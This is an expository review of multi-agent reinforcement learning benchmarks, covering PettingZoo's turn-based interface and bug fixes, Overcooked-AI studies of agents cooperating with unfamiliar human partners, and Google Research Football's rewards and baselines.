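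These are fair criticisms of game trees as an interface for every kind of game. But OpenSpiel uses the stored history to go back and try other branches when it computes a best response. PettingZoo's commands only run a game forwards, so a researcher who wants to know a policy's exploitability has to use something else.

Terry and colleagues prove that every POSG has an equivalent AEC game, and vice versa. To turn a simultaneous game with eight agents into an AEC game, they replace each step with nine. In the first eight, the agents choose their actions one by one without seeing each other's. In the ninth, the environment carries out all eight actions together. The probabilities of the resulting states are the same as in the original game, and so are the agents' observations and rewards. To turn an AEC game into a simultaneous one, they add whose turn it is to the state and ignore the actions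 of all other agents. If the rewards are random, the state has to include those too.

So the case for the cycle depends on convenience and on the mistakes programmers tend to make. *Multi Agent*, a guide to another reinforcement-learning library, explains that the library supports only simultaneous environments because they include turn-based ones as a special case. This is true in theory, but simultaneous environments can equally be treated as a special case of turn-based ones.

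PettingZoo has a second, parallel interface for simultaneous games. The user submits a dictionary of actions keyed by agent name and gets back similar dictionaries of observations, rewards, signals that the game is over, and extra information. This saves time with many agents because the program doesn't need a separate round of commands for each one. Terry and colleagues expect the one-at-a-time (AEC) interface to slow down seriously with significantly more than 10,000 agents. PettingZoo can convert environments between the two forms, but the Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* page lists restrictions, such as that an AEC environment must update its world only once, at the end of each cycle.

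### Two agents enter one square

A race condition is an error in which the outcome depends on the order in which a program happens to process actions that should be simultaneous. Terry and colleagues give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who try to enter the same square. Suppose the square contains an apple worth 1, with Alice to its left and Bob to its right. Both see that no one is in the square and step towards it. The program processes Alice first, so she moves into the square and gets the apple. When it processes Bob, the square is occupied, so he stays where he is.

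Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0 every time they compete for a square. If they swap names but keep their places, the agent on the right wins instead. A coin toss would give each of them 0.5 on average. A researcher who controlled Alice with one algorithm and Bob with an equally good one would wrongly conclude that the first was better. The rule also makes learning harder for Bob, because the square is free when he chooses his move but taken by the time the program carries it out.

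In the agent-environment cycle, Alice moves and the environment updates before Bob chooses, so he sees her in the square and can go elsewhere. His information is accurate, but Alice still gets the first pick. To make the game fair, the programmer has to vary the turn order, which the next-agent function allows.

Terry and colleagues found a less obvious bug in real code, an open-source version of Cleanup. In this grid world, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if someone cleans the river. Cleaning benefits everyone but takes time away from collecting. The program settled collisions fairly, by choosing one of the agents at random, but it mishandled the beams that agents use for cleaning.

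A beam travels up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty river tile, which it cleans. Two dirty tiles might lie one behind the other, with agent A able to reach only the near one and agent B in line with both. If A fires first, it cleans the near tile, and B's beam passes over it and cleans the far one. If B fires first, its beam stops at the near tile and the far one stays dirty. The program always fired the beams in the order of the agents' numbers, so the same positions and actions could clean one tile or two, depending only on how the agents were numbered.

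Terry and colleagues say the bug went unnoticed for years. They demonstrate it with a worked example but don't estimate how much it changed published scores. In the group's earlier paper on the model, *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020), they say they developed the model after finding this bug and a problem in Pursuit.

They also claim that interfaces based on the cycle prevent this kind of bug entirely, which is too strong. In the nine-step version of a simultaneous game, the environment carries out all eight actions in the last step, so it still needs a rule for collisions. The same is true of any AEC environment that updates only at the end of each cycle, as PettingZoo requires for conversion to the parallel form. The cycle removes the problem only if the environment updates after each action and the next agent sees the result.

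*Multi-Agent Environments for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2024) uses the cycle for this reason. Its delivery vehicles choose their next stops one after another, so the program doesn't have to resolve conflicts between simultaneous choices.

### Two lines of code in Pursuit

Pursuit takes place on a 16 × 16 grid with an obstacle in the middle. Eight learning agents, the pursuers, chase 30 evaders that move at random. Each pursuer sees only the 7 × 7 area around itself. When pursuers completely surround an evader, each of them receives a reward of 5 and the evader disappears. A pursuer also receives 0.01 for touching an evader.

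In the original code, the pursuers moved first, then the evaders moved, and then the program checked for captures and gave out rewards. An evader could therefore slip out of a completed ring before the program counted the capture. A pursuer could also earn a reward because an evader had wandered into it. In both cases the reward depended partly on a random move made after the pursuers had acted. This was easy to miss when the reward came all at once at the end of the round. Once Terry and colleagues treated the round as a series of steps, they had to ask which step had earned each part of the reward.

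They removed the part that came from the evaders' moves, a change they call reward pruning. The change only required swapping two lines of code whose order had seemed unimportant. They trained agents four times with the change and four times without it, using Ape-X DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The agents did better with the change every time, and earned 22.03% more reward on average. With PPO, the average gain was 16.12%.

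It is not clear how much of this gain comes from better learning. Swapping the lines also changes what counts as a capture, so the same policy might score higher under the new order without having learned more. Scoring both sets of agents under the same rule would test for this, but we can't tell from the account of the experiment whether Terry and colleagues did so. Still, the result shows that a detail researchers wouldn't normally report can change a score by about as much as a new algorithm might.

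The interface helped the researchers notice the problem in Pursuit, though they could have made the same correction in a simultaneous environment. PettingZoo's own games have had similar faults. In December 2022 a contributor fixed an error in Waterworld, a game in which agents hunt for food and avoid poison. The error had made the program pick the wrong agent when adding rewards. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for PettingZoo list this fix and many others.

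### What the library contains now

About half of PettingZoo's six original families had existed only as unmaintained research code that was hard to install, so a large part of Terry and colleagues' contribution was getting them to run. The table shows what has happened to each family.

| Family | Contents at publication | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Multiplayer console games, mostly competitive or mixed; all players see the same screen | Still in the library |
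| Butterfly | Five new games: Pistonball, Knights Archers Zombies, Cooperative Pong, Prison, Prospector | First three remain; the other two left in 2022 |
| Classic | Board and card games, including chess, Go, Uno and poker | Mahjong, Dou Dizhu, backgammon and checkers left in 2022 |
| MAgent | Battles and hunts on a grid, with support for thousands of agents | Separate package, MAgent2, since 2022 |
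| Particle games (MPE) | Nine small tasks in which agents move, push and communicate | Separate package, MPE2; removed from PettingZoo in April 2026 |
| SISL | Pursuit, Waterworld, Multiwalker | Waterworld left in April 2026 |

The Butterfly games differ greatly in difficulty. In Prison, each agent walks back and forth in its own cell and never affects the others, so the game is useful for finding bugs but barely tests multi-agent learning. Prospector was meant to be very hard, with two kinds of agents and rare rewards. Terry and colleagues trained PPO on every Butterfly game except Prison. It learned optimal policies in Pistonball and Cooperative Pong, and reasonable but imperfect ones in Knights Archers Zombies and Prospector. A new algorithm might learn faster than PPO in the first two, but it could not improve on PPO's final score.

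Backgammon is still available through the OpenSpiel wrapper in Shimmy, a Farama Foundation package. PettingZoo's version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has also run on OpenSpiel since August 2023, because the maintainers considered OpenSpiel's code faster and better tested. Shimmy's *Release Notes* list version 2.0.1, from April 2026, as the latest.

The Farama Foundation notes that some games in the OpenSpiel wrapper don't support random seeds, the starting numbers that let a researcher repeat the same chance events. The wrapped games also have no parallel form. When a game provides both a current observation and a full information state, the wrapper uses the current observation, which can leave out earlier events. An agent trained through the wrapper may therefore have less information than OpenSpiel's exact algorithms assume.

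PettingZoo is still maintained, but changes slowly. It had a release in January 2024 and the next in April 2025. Version 1.26.0 followed on 26 April 2026, adding support for Python 3.13 and 3.14, and a small update, 1.26.1, came out the next day. The Farama Foundation's *Pursuit* page describes a change for version 1.27.0.

An earlier change to the interface also affects learning. Until 2022, PettingZoo used a single signal, "done", to mark the end of an agent's game. It now distinguishes termination, when the game has ended, from truncation, when it has reached a time limit. No further reward is possible after termination, but an agent whose game was truncated might have earned more had it continued. A learning algorithm that treated truncation as termination would therefore undervalue the agent's final position.

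### What a PettingZoo score leaves open

To interpret a PettingZoo score, readers need to know both the game and its version. Each environment's name ends in a version number, which the Farama Foundation raises whenever a change might affect learning. Pursuit is now at v5. Version 3 corrected a fault in what the agents could see. Version 4, from December 2021, changed how they share rewards, and according to the release notes, the game "is now learnable". The 22% gain predates that change, so the scores behind it aren't directly comparable with today's.

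Other changes closed loopholes. Until June 2021, a Pong player could stall forever without penalty by refusing to serve. An agent that did so would never concede another point, so a researcher looking only at its reward might mistake stalling for good defence.

Readers also need to know the settings. In the current version of Pursuit, a researcher can change the number of agents on each side, how far the pursuers can see, and whether they share their rewards. Each choice can change the total reward. Studies of Google Research Football also use inconsistent settings, even though they all use one game.

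In competitive games, the score also depends on the opponent. If two copies of the same agent play a zero-sum game against each other, their average reward is zero however well they play. PettingZoo doesn't specify an opponent, and it has no standard set of unfamiliar partners for its cooperative games, although the interface allows both. Shimmy also provides access to Melting Pot, a DeepMind collection of more than 50 games with over 250 test scenarios. According to the Farama Foundation's *Shimmy Compatibility Wrappers* page, the scenarios assess how agents behave with both familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

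Even in a cooperative game with fixed settings, the reward may be a poor measure of how well the agents did the task. In April 2026, the maintainers of the particle games added an option to report facts such as how many landmarks or prey the agents had captured. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for MPE2 explain that the rewards generally didn't show how effective a policy was.

PettingZoo was arguably never meant to supply a single score. The Farama Foundation calls it *An API standard for multi-agent reinforcement learning* and describes the included games as reference environments. A standard has to work for people who want to measure different things. Exploitability suits a small poker game but would not show whether a Pistonball agent could work with a new partner. Building either test into the interface would make it less useful to people measuring something else.

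This is a good defence of the interface, but it is less convincing for the bundled games, which Terry and colleagues themselves present as benchmarks. They also suggested a service where agents from different researchers could play each other, which would have given the competitive games a common pool of opponents. PettingZoo's release notes up to April 2026 don't mention such a service.

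## Overcooked-AI: testing agents with unfamiliar partners and people

PettingZoo leaves it to researchers to find unfamiliar partners for a cooperative agent, while Overcooked-AI is designed to test how well an agent works with them. Carroll and colleagues built it to examine self-play and similar training methods, which had produced famous victories in Go, Dota and StarCraft. Agents trained this way can beat people without having met any in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that they would be much worse at helping people, because a person's mistakes help an agent playing against them but hurt one working with them.

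### Two small game trees

The argument uses two games in which the agent moves first and a person replies. The first is zero-sum, so the person wants the agent's reward to be as low as possible. If the agent goes right, it expects the person to reply left, which gives the agent 3. It expects less from going left, so it goes right. If the person then replies right by mistake, the agent gets 7. Because the agent had planned for the worst case, a mistake by the person could only help it.

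The second is a common-payoff game. Both players get 8, the best result, if the agent goes left and the person replies correctly. The agent expects a competent partner, so it goes left, but the person replies incorrectly and both get 1, the lowest reward in the game. This time the agent had planned for the best case, so a mistake by the person could only lower the reward. A cautious agent could choose the branch with the better worst case, but it would give up the 8 even with a partner who plays perfectly.

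Cooperation can also fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the card game Hanabi together and began using the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play. A person who didn't know this convention would misread these hints.

Mixed teams of people and agents had already done well in Dota and a capture-the-flag game, which seems to count against the argument. Carroll and colleagues reply that those teams may have done well because of the agents' individual skill. They wanted a game in which coordination itself was difficult.

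### The kitchen and its five layouts

Each cook has six actions: moving in four directions, staying put, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 steps for the soup. One of them then puts it on a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns both cooks a reward of 20. Onions and dishes never run out. A game lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups were delivered in that time.

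| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs, so the pair should divide the work accordingly |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel between opposite corners of a ring and have to agree on a direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint plan, but they can't collide |
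| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the middle counter is faster than carrying them around, but less obvious |

In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, a soup is ready and a second pot needs another onion. The agent is better placed to deliver the soup, and the person to add the onion. But the person is near the dishes and seems about to fetch one. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn round for the onion, so it goes for a dish too. Both cooks then fetch dishes, and the second pot stays unfinished.

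### Training with a model of human play

To test agents with a stand-in for a person, Carroll and colleagues first recruited people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and recorded them playing in pairs. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. This left about 16 games for most layouts, and 12 for Forced Coordination, each around 1,200 steps long.

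The researchers randomly split the human games from each layout into two groups and trained a model of human play on each group. They used behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem. The model receives a description of the kitchen in 64 numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the cook, and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training raises the probability of the action the person took. One model served as a training partner, and the other was the proxy human, which most agents played with only in the test.

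Each model therefore learned from about eight games. The models tended to get stuck, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models played about as well as an average person on the first three layouts in the table, but much worse on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues then trained several kinds of agent separately for each layout. One learned by PPO in self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and the program regularly replaced the worst with a modified copy of the best. A third, the human-aware agent, learned by PPO with the first human model as its partner. On most layouts it began in self-play and switched gradually to the human model, because agents that started with a competent human model often let it do all the cooking. The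 team also tested the first human model as an agent.

The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves but much worse with the proxy human, and they struggled to match even the plain imitation model. The human-aware agent did better. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since the proxy cooked less well than a trained agent. To account for this, the team trained a reference agent with the proxy itself. That agent scored far more than the self-play agent did with the same partner, so the proxy's lack of skill can't explain the whole drop.

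The team also tested planning programs on the two layouts where the computation was feasible. A planner that worked out the best moves for both cooks did even better with a copy of itself than the self-play agent did. Its score dropped sharply with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did well, but one that used the other human model often got stuck in loops. It couldn't break out of them because the team had removed all randomness from these agents to save computation.

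### Sixty people instead of a proxy

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people. Each played all five layouts with one of three agents: self-play, population-based or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored highest on three layouts and about as well as the best alternative on the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some cases, its teams outscored pairs of people.

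The advantage was smaller than with the proxy, and its statistical significance depends on whether uncooperative games are included. Many participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. The team excluded 41 such games across the three groups. With them included, the difference from self-play just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06).

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when its partner was in the way. People learned to move aside during a game, but the proxy could not. People's adaptation helped the self-play agent more than the human-aware agent, whose behaviour required less adjustment. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the human model also imitated people poorly, so training with it prepared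 an agent for the wrong partner behaviour too.

People couldn't compensate for all of the self-play agent's weaknesses. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it moved as if traffic went only one way during each part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

The paper also offers another explanation for the main result. The human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to more situations. This variety may have helped, rather than the model's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also make agents more robust, and the planners, which can plan from any situation, showed a similar pattern. But a population of three agents that train together may not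 offer much variety, and later experiments suggest that unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure. The team wanted to try training one agent on many layouts to see whether self-play would then produce more general habits.

### Partners with different habits

Collecting human games for every new task is expensive, so many later researchers instead train a varied set of artificial partners, then train one agent to work with all of them. In fictitious co-play, a common baseline, the partners come from separate self-play runs and include earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. Maximum entropy population training (MEP) also rewards partners for taking actions that are rare in the group.

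In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) object that all these partners still try to maximise the game's score, while people may have other preferences. In their Distant Tomato layout, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes more walking. Every partner trained by fictitious co-play made onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the final agent added onions and ruined it.

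Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives some partners a private reward. This reward is the sum of event counts, such as onions picked up or soups delivered, each multiplied by a randomly chosen weight. A partner with a large negative weight on picking up onions will avoid them. Another agent trains alongside each partner to maximise the ordinary score. HSP then removes near-duplicate partners and trains the final agent with 36 partners, half chosen for their unusual preferences and half from MEP.

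With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent averaged 278 points in the Distant Tomato layout, while agents from three other methods averaged between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues wrote the script to represent a strong preference, so the gap is weak evidence of how the agents would do with ordinary players. They therefore also tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five layouts. When people were free to experiment, they preferred the HSP agent. When asked to score as highly as possible, they did about equally well with every agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but better with HSP in Counter Circuit and Many Orders. In Many Orders, which has three pots, HSP averaged 383 points, while the other agents mostly ignored the middle pot and averaged 317 to 324.

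Partners can also differ in ways that don't affect how well they cooperate. Two pairs of cooks may take different routes to the pot but still work well together if they swap members. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore presents a method, CoMeDi, for finding incompatible conventions. It trains each new pair to do well together but badly with members of earlier pairs.

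This goal invites sabotage. A cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start, and if its partner doesn't react as expected, refuse to work. The pair would then look different from earlier ones even if it cooked in the same way. CoMeDi therefore starts some practice games from positions reached with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, and rewards the pair for cooperating from there. An odd reaction no longer tells the cook that sabotage will pay. Training minimises

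−(self-play reward) + α × (cross-play reward) − β × (reward from the mixed positions),

where α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

In tests with 25 people on Coordination Ring, the final agent's average score was 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without the mixed positions and 2.08 for plain self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of eight conventions people were following. By their estimate, 20 of the 25 most often followed the convention that plain self-play had found, yet the self-play agent scored lowest. No one followed a single convention throughout, so an agent also seems to need to cope with a partner who departs from the usual pattern. However, the estimates come from games with the CoMeDi agent, and some people may have been following its lead.

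In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues use a simpler way to vary partners. They choose a situation in the game and penalise a partner for getting close to it. A partner that loses points for using one side of the kitchen, for example, has to learn another route. With a single blocked situation, the partner's reward at each step is

ordinary reward − α / (distance from the blocked situation + ε),

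where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Blocking an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the program gradually stops choosing situations that greatly reduce the score. The final agent, which has no penalties, practises half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

The table below gives average scores from this study, with cross-play between separate runs of the same method.

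| Layout | Plain PPO, self-play | Plain PPO, cross-play | Fictitious co-play, cross-play | State blocking, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, plain PPO scored 500 in self-play and 499 in cross-play. That layout barely tests whether separately trained agents can work together, so including it in an average makes every method look more robust.

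Kang and colleagues also tested seven methods with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and layout, without knowing which method had produced the agent. State blocking scored highest on all five layouts, both with people and with proxy humans. It also caused the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for teamwork. But Kang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength and the number of blocked situations separately for each layout, which may account for some of state blocking's lead.

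### Agents that adapt during play

Another approach is to work out what kind of partner the agent has and adapt to it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, train a neural network on recordings of artificial cooks and group the cooks' behaviour into a few styles. Their agent, TALENTS, learns a suitable response to each style. During a game, it predicts the partner's next action under each style and gives more weight to the styles for which its predictions are accurate.

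Suppose there are two styles, "onions" and "plates", each with a weight of 0.5. The partner picks up an onion, which has a probability of 0.8 under the onion style and 0.2 under the plate style. In the simplest version of the rule, the program multiplies the weights by these probabilities, giving 0.4 and 0.1, then scales them to 0.8 and 0.2 so they add up to 1. It then takes a tenth of each weight and splits the sum equally between the styles, giving 0.77 and 0.23. The agent responds to the style with the larger weight.

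The sharing step stops any weight from falling close to zero, so the agent can adapt quickly. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this step failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half.

The researchers tested TALENTS with 119 people in a harder version of the kitchen with two recipes, time limits on orders, and bonuses for fast delivery. Each participant played one layout for four minutes with each of three agents. TALENTS teams scored significantly more than teams with either of the other agents. With artificial partners, however, TALENTS did badly on the Forced Coordination layout, averaging 57 compared with 79 for an agent that had trained with the same population but did not identify styles. The researchers think that because neither cook can score alone on that layout, practising with incompetent partners gave TALENTS too little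 reward to learn from.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to adapt to a partner from one game to the next. They first trained 36 partners with different preferences and, for each partner, an agent that responded well to it. The transformer then learned to predict that agent's actions from a record of five games with the partner. With a new partner, the record starts empty and fills up as they play, while the network doesn't change. CooT's scores with artificial partners improved over about the first 15 games.

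In a study with 36 people on Coordination Ring, each participant played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points and MEP 53.0, although the reported ranges around these averages overlap. Half of the participants chose CooT as their favourite. Over eight rounds, the agent and the person both had time to learn each other's habits, so the averages measure more than success at a first meeting. The score doesn't separate the agent's learning from the person's.

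### How well simulated partners predict results with people

Tests with artificial partners are much quicker than studies with people, and researchers often use them to compare methods. But the ranking can change when people replace the artificial partners. In the CooT study, HSP had the highest average with artificial partners on Coordination Ring, at 41.1, but the lowest with people, at 40.5. An agent that imitated well-matched partners came last of the four with artificial partners, at 26.2, but reached 51.0 with people. CooT moved from third to first. The top three scores with artificial partners were close, so their order means little, but HSP's fall to last place is harder to dismiss.

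These artificial partners had invented preferences, whereas proxy humans learn from recordings of people. But Yu and colleagues compared the movements of the 2019 proxy humans with those of real players and found that the models covered only a narrow part of what people do. HSP and MEP performed almost equally well with these models on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. With people, HSP was clearly better on Counter Circuit, partly because it passed onions across the counter more often.

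Proxy scores also depend heavily on how well researchers implement each method. On Asymmetric Advantages, the best published score with these human models had been 141 from one starting position and 85 from the other. When Yu and colleagues trained fictitious co-play themselves, it scored 283 and 204. Their own versions of the four methods differed by at most 23 points from either position. A new method may therefore beat an old published score because of better training rather than a better idea.

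Results with proxies sometimes match results with people. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the same method came first with both on every layout. A proxy can show that an agent is too rigid to work with anyone but its own copies, but it is less reliable for choosing between agents that have all passed that test.

### Speed, seats and team size

In the study by Li, Shi and colleagues, the game ran at ten steps a second. An agent can act at every step, but people usually manage only three or four actions a second. A fast agent could raise the team's score by doing most of the cooking itself, even if it coordinated poorly. The researchers therefore slowed the agents to human speed, but they warn that this may interfere with the agents' long-term planning. If so, a slowed agent's score may understate what it learned in training.

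Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, instead made the game wait until every player had chosen an action. This removes the agent's speed advantage, but also the time pressure that helps make the original video game hard for people.

Sheng and Paleja's study is also one of the few with more than two cooks. Ten people each played with one agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. During training, their method rewards an action if it makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. It also rewards an agent for moving towards patterns that earlier high-scoring teams had used. The study tested three layouts with two team sizes. In two of these six settings, the method scored significantly higher than both MEP and GAMMA, another partner-diversity method. In Pipeline, where onions have to pass through several hands, two-cook teams averaged 251 points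 with the new method, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination with three cooks, the averages were 479 with the new method, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. With only ten teams in each setting, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

An agent that consults a language model before every action may respond too slowly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the language model only to prepare the agent. It writes a program of if-then rules, with one part to predict the partner's behaviour and another to choose the agent's action. After each trial, the language model reads a record of the trial and revises the rules that seem to have caused trouble. The finished program plays without the language model, which cut response times by 97.1% in their tests. People can also read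 the program's rules.

The results also show how much a cook's starting position can affect the score, which an average over both positions would hide. In Forced Coordination, an agent from population-based training averaged 21 points with artificial partners in one position and 61 in the other. In the second position it beat all eight other methods, including the rule-based program, which averaged 36.

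### What the kitchen measures well and poorly

Overcooked-AI makes it cheap to test agents with real people. Participants in the TALENTS study received $7 for about half an hour, plus up to $3 for good performance, so payments to all 119 totaled less than $1,200. The rules are quick to learn, and the game runs in a web browser.

The environment also makes the causes of failure easy to see. When a team scores badly, a researcher can watch the recording and find that the agent blocked a corridor or put an onion in the wrong pot. Researchers can easily count these events to check whether a higher score came from fewer collisions or from the agent doing more of the work itself. Far fewer failures in a football match have such obvious causes.

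The game's simplicity makes these tests practical but limits what they measure. The original game has one recipe, so the partners rarely disagree about what to make. Adding tomatoes exposed a problem that had not shown up in the onion-only layouts. Both cooks also see the whole kitchen, so they never have to tell each other anything about it. A later version, OvercookedV2, addresses this limitation by hiding some information. The game also has only two cooks, so it doesn't test whether an agent can fit in with people who are already coordinating with each other.

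Most researchers also train a separate agent for each layout, as Carroll and colleagues did. The average score over the five layouts therefore measures how well five specialists handle a new partner, each in a kitchen where it may have practised for millions of steps. It doesn't show whether any of them has learned to cooperate in general. Cross-environment cooperation, one of the methods in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, trains one agent across varied kitchens. That agent scored 175 in cross-play on Coordination Ring, against 316 for state blocking, even though it trained for three billion steps instead of 30 million. But the state-blocking agent had to learn only one kitchen.

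## Google Research Football: long matches in a physical simulation

Kurach and colleagues built Google Research Football because they thought agents should also face tasks for which nobody can compute near-optimal play. A planning program can do this for both cooks on some Overcooked-AI layouts, but not for a football match. Unlike a chess program, which has the exact rules and can try out moves before playing one, a football agent has to discover what its actions do by playing. A good pass may not lead to a goal until several hundred steps later.

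Randomness in the simulator, such as variation in how the ball bounces, means an agent has to react to what it sees. In a deterministic game against a fixed opponent, an agent can learn one winning sequence of actions and repeat it without paying attention to the pitch. Kurach and colleagues released their code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone inspect, modify and redistribute it.

Later experience with a rival environment, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, gave this view some support. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* that many algorithms had come close to the best possible results in this popular set of small battles, and that critics complained it had too little randomness. Researchers who wanted a harder test turned to Google Research Football.

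### Inside the engine

An agent chooses an action every 100 milliseconds, so a match of 3,000 steps lasts five minutes. EnvPool, a package that runs many copies of an environment at once, lists 19 actions: eight directions of movement, three kinds of pass (short, long and high), a shot, a sliding tackle, sprinting, dribbling, doing nothing, and three actions that stop a run, a sprint or a dribble. The stop actions exist because a player who starts sprinting keeps sprinting until the agent ends it.

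The engine offers three kinds of observation. The first is the picture on the screen. The second is a coarse map made of four grids, each 72 cells by 96, which mark the agent's own team, the other team, the ball and the active player. A single map shows where everyone is but not how fast they are moving, so the agent needs several in a row to work out speed. The third is a list of 115 numbers giving the players' positions and directions, the state of the ball, who has it, which player is active, and whether play has stopped for something like a corner kick.

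Many researchers add to this list. In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) extended it to 268 numbers, including flags for teammates who might be offside. Song and colleagues found that agents learned more efficiently with extra features such as the relative position of the closest opponent. A good score can therefore come partly from information the researchers worked out for the agent.

The opposing bot's strength is adjustable, with suggested settings of 0.05 for easy and 0.95 for hard. According to Song and colleagues, the setting mainly changes how quickly the bot reacts rather than its strategy. An agent that finds a gap in the easy bot's defence may well find the same gap in the hard bot's, but open for less time.

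According to Google Research's announcement of the environment, the default randomness affects both the opponent's actions and the physics, and the deterministic mode removes both. Researchers can still repeat a random match. EnvPool's developers check that the same seed and actions always reproduce the same match in their version, and that a different seed changes it.

### Two rewards and one worked attack

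The scoring reward, 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one, gives an untrained agent little to learn from. A goal may also come long after the moves that made it possible. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Song and colleagues used 0.995 in full matches, so a goal 500 steps (50 seconds) after a pass counts for 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.08, in evaluating the pass. Lin and colleagues used 0.999, so the same goal would count for about 0.61.

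The checkpoint reward adds ten bonuses of 0.1, one for each zone the team brings the ball into as it nears the opposing goal. When the team scores, it also receives any bonuses it has not yet collected. Suppose a team moves the ball through the first six zones, earning 0.6, and then scores from the sixth. It receives 1 for the goal and 0.4 for the four remaining bonuses. The total is 2.0, the same as if it had carried the ball through all ten zones before scoring. Without this rule, the long shot would have brought the total to only 1.6, and the agent would have had a reason to turn down good chances from a distance.

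A team can earn each bonus only once per match, so a second goal adds only 1. A team that wins 3–1 earns 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. A team that takes the ball into every zone but loses 1–0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a team that never leaves its own half and draws 0–0. The bonuses make little difference to the total in a high-scoring match, but they are half of it in a short attack that ends with the first goal. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such attacks, and the highest possible reward there is 2.0. A learning curve from such an experiment is hard to interpret without knowing whether it shows goals or reward.

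Without the hints, teams can learn a useless strategy. When Song and colleagues trained five-a-side teams that were rewarded only for goals, the players learned to hold on to the ball without ever attacking. The researchers think the teams became cautious because they conceded early in training and rarely scored. The problem was milder with eleven a side, perhaps because more players made an accidental goal more likely.

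### The 2019 baselines

Kurach and colleagues trained agents with PPO, Ape-X DQN and IMPALA, a method in which many copies of the game run in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. After 500 million steps, the IMPALA agent trained with checkpoint bonuses beat the hard bot by an average of 3.15 goals, while the one trained only on goals lost by an average of 0.47. These averages don't include the bonuses, but the bonuses gave the better agent prior knowledge that moving the ball towards the other goal helps.

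Five hundred million steps is about 167,000 matches, or 19 months of continuous play. The baselines are now mainly of historical interest, but readers still mistake the 3.15 for the result of a team of eleven learning agents.

### One learner and ten bots

A single agent achieved this by controlling the active player while the default bot moved the rest of the team. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) describes this bot's behaviour as basic, such as running towards the ball when it doesn't have possession. No other player on either team is learning, so to the agent the other 21 players are part of the environment. Song and colleagues therefore describe the original benchmark as single-agent.

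Kurach and colleagues ran one small experiment on controlling more players. In a practice scenario where three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper, the policy controlled one, two or all three of the attackers. Training was slower at first with more players to control, but after 50 million steps the average scores were 0.68 with one player, 0.81 with two and 0.86 with three, where 1 would mean a goal from every attack.

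Learned teammates were better than the bot, and most of the gain came from replacing the first bot. The experiment does not show why. The attackers may have learned to work together, or the bot may be such a poor attacker that any trained player would improve on it. A single policy also controlled several players, which is easier than having separate agents predict what the others will do.

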